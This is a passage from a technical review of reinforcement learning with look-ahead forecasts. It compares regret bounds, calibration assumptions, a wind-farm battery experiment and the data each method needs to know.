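where ε now stands for the forecast error. For γ = 0.9 and exact forecasts, the limit is 3.5 out of a possible 10 when K = 10, and 0.4 when K = 30. The second term is the same size as in the 2025 paper and does not grow with K. Lu and colleagues prove that neither term can be improved by more than a constant factor in general. An earlier paper, *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024), likewise found under certain assumptions that regret falls exponentially as the forecast window grows, in environments that change over time.

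The error ε is hard to keep small in a large MDP because it averages, over forecasts, the largest difference in any row between the forecast and what actually happens. Suppose a forecast has 1,000 rows, each giving one next state a probability of 99 per cent, and that state is correct 99 per cent of the time. If the rows are independent, at least one is almost certainly wrong, so ε is close to 2 and the bound is vacuous.

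The successor paper also shows that, even in that case, forecasts can never make the optimal policy worse than it would be without them. This requires the forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that a next state with a forecast probability of 70 per cent follows 70 per cent of the time. Both papers use "consistency" for the condition that forecasts match the true transition probabilities on average, not for performance under good advice.

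Forecasts that match the true frequencies on average can still mislead an agent. Suppose the forecasts for the two doors are always reversed, so each door still looks good half the time, which is the correct frequency. An agent that trusts the forecasts picks a bad door whenever at least one door looks good. It earns a reward only when both look bad, which gives an average of 0.25 per step, half of what it would earn without forecasts. Neither paper has a fallback for this case, and their bounds on the loss offer no protection once the error is large.

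In the 2025 experiment, BOLA controlled a battery at a wind farm to reduce penalties for supplying too much or too little power. Savings grew as the forecast window increased from one step to four, and the first step brought the largest gain. Savings fell roughly in proportion to forecast error, and they fell faster for longer windows. Every version still beat the policy without forecasts at 30 per cent relative error. These results are encouraging for ordinary noise, but the experiment did not test misleading forecasts.

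### What each method needs to know

The successor paper, by Lu and colleagues, assumes that forecasts are calibrated, so the agent never has to check the transition rows they cover. If forecasts cover 8 of 10 actions, the agent has to learn only the other 20 per cent of the rows, with the usual number of samples for each. The calibration assumption explains the apparent conflict between the paper's sample bound and the impossibility result of Lyu and colleagues.

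| Method | What the user must know | If the prediction is badly wrong | Growth with the number of states S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Plan for the Worst With Advice* | A set that contains the true model | The worst case over the set still applies | Robust value iteration updates every state |
| Lyu and colleagues | The rewards, with samples available from any state and action | A guarantee requires at least the prediction-free number of samples | Samples grow with N, the number of state-action pairs |
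| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | That forecasts are calibrated, with past forecasts to learn from | No guarantee | One stored value per state, and planning time that grows like S² |

The method in the successor paper needs few sample forecasts, and their number hardly depends on S, but each forecast is a complete table of transition probabilities. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and K = 10, one forecast has 100,000 rows of 1,000 probabilities each. For the robot arm with 10¹⁴ states, even a one-step model would have 10¹⁵ rows. In the linear control problems, by contrast, a disturbance forecast is one short vector per step, even though the states are continuous.
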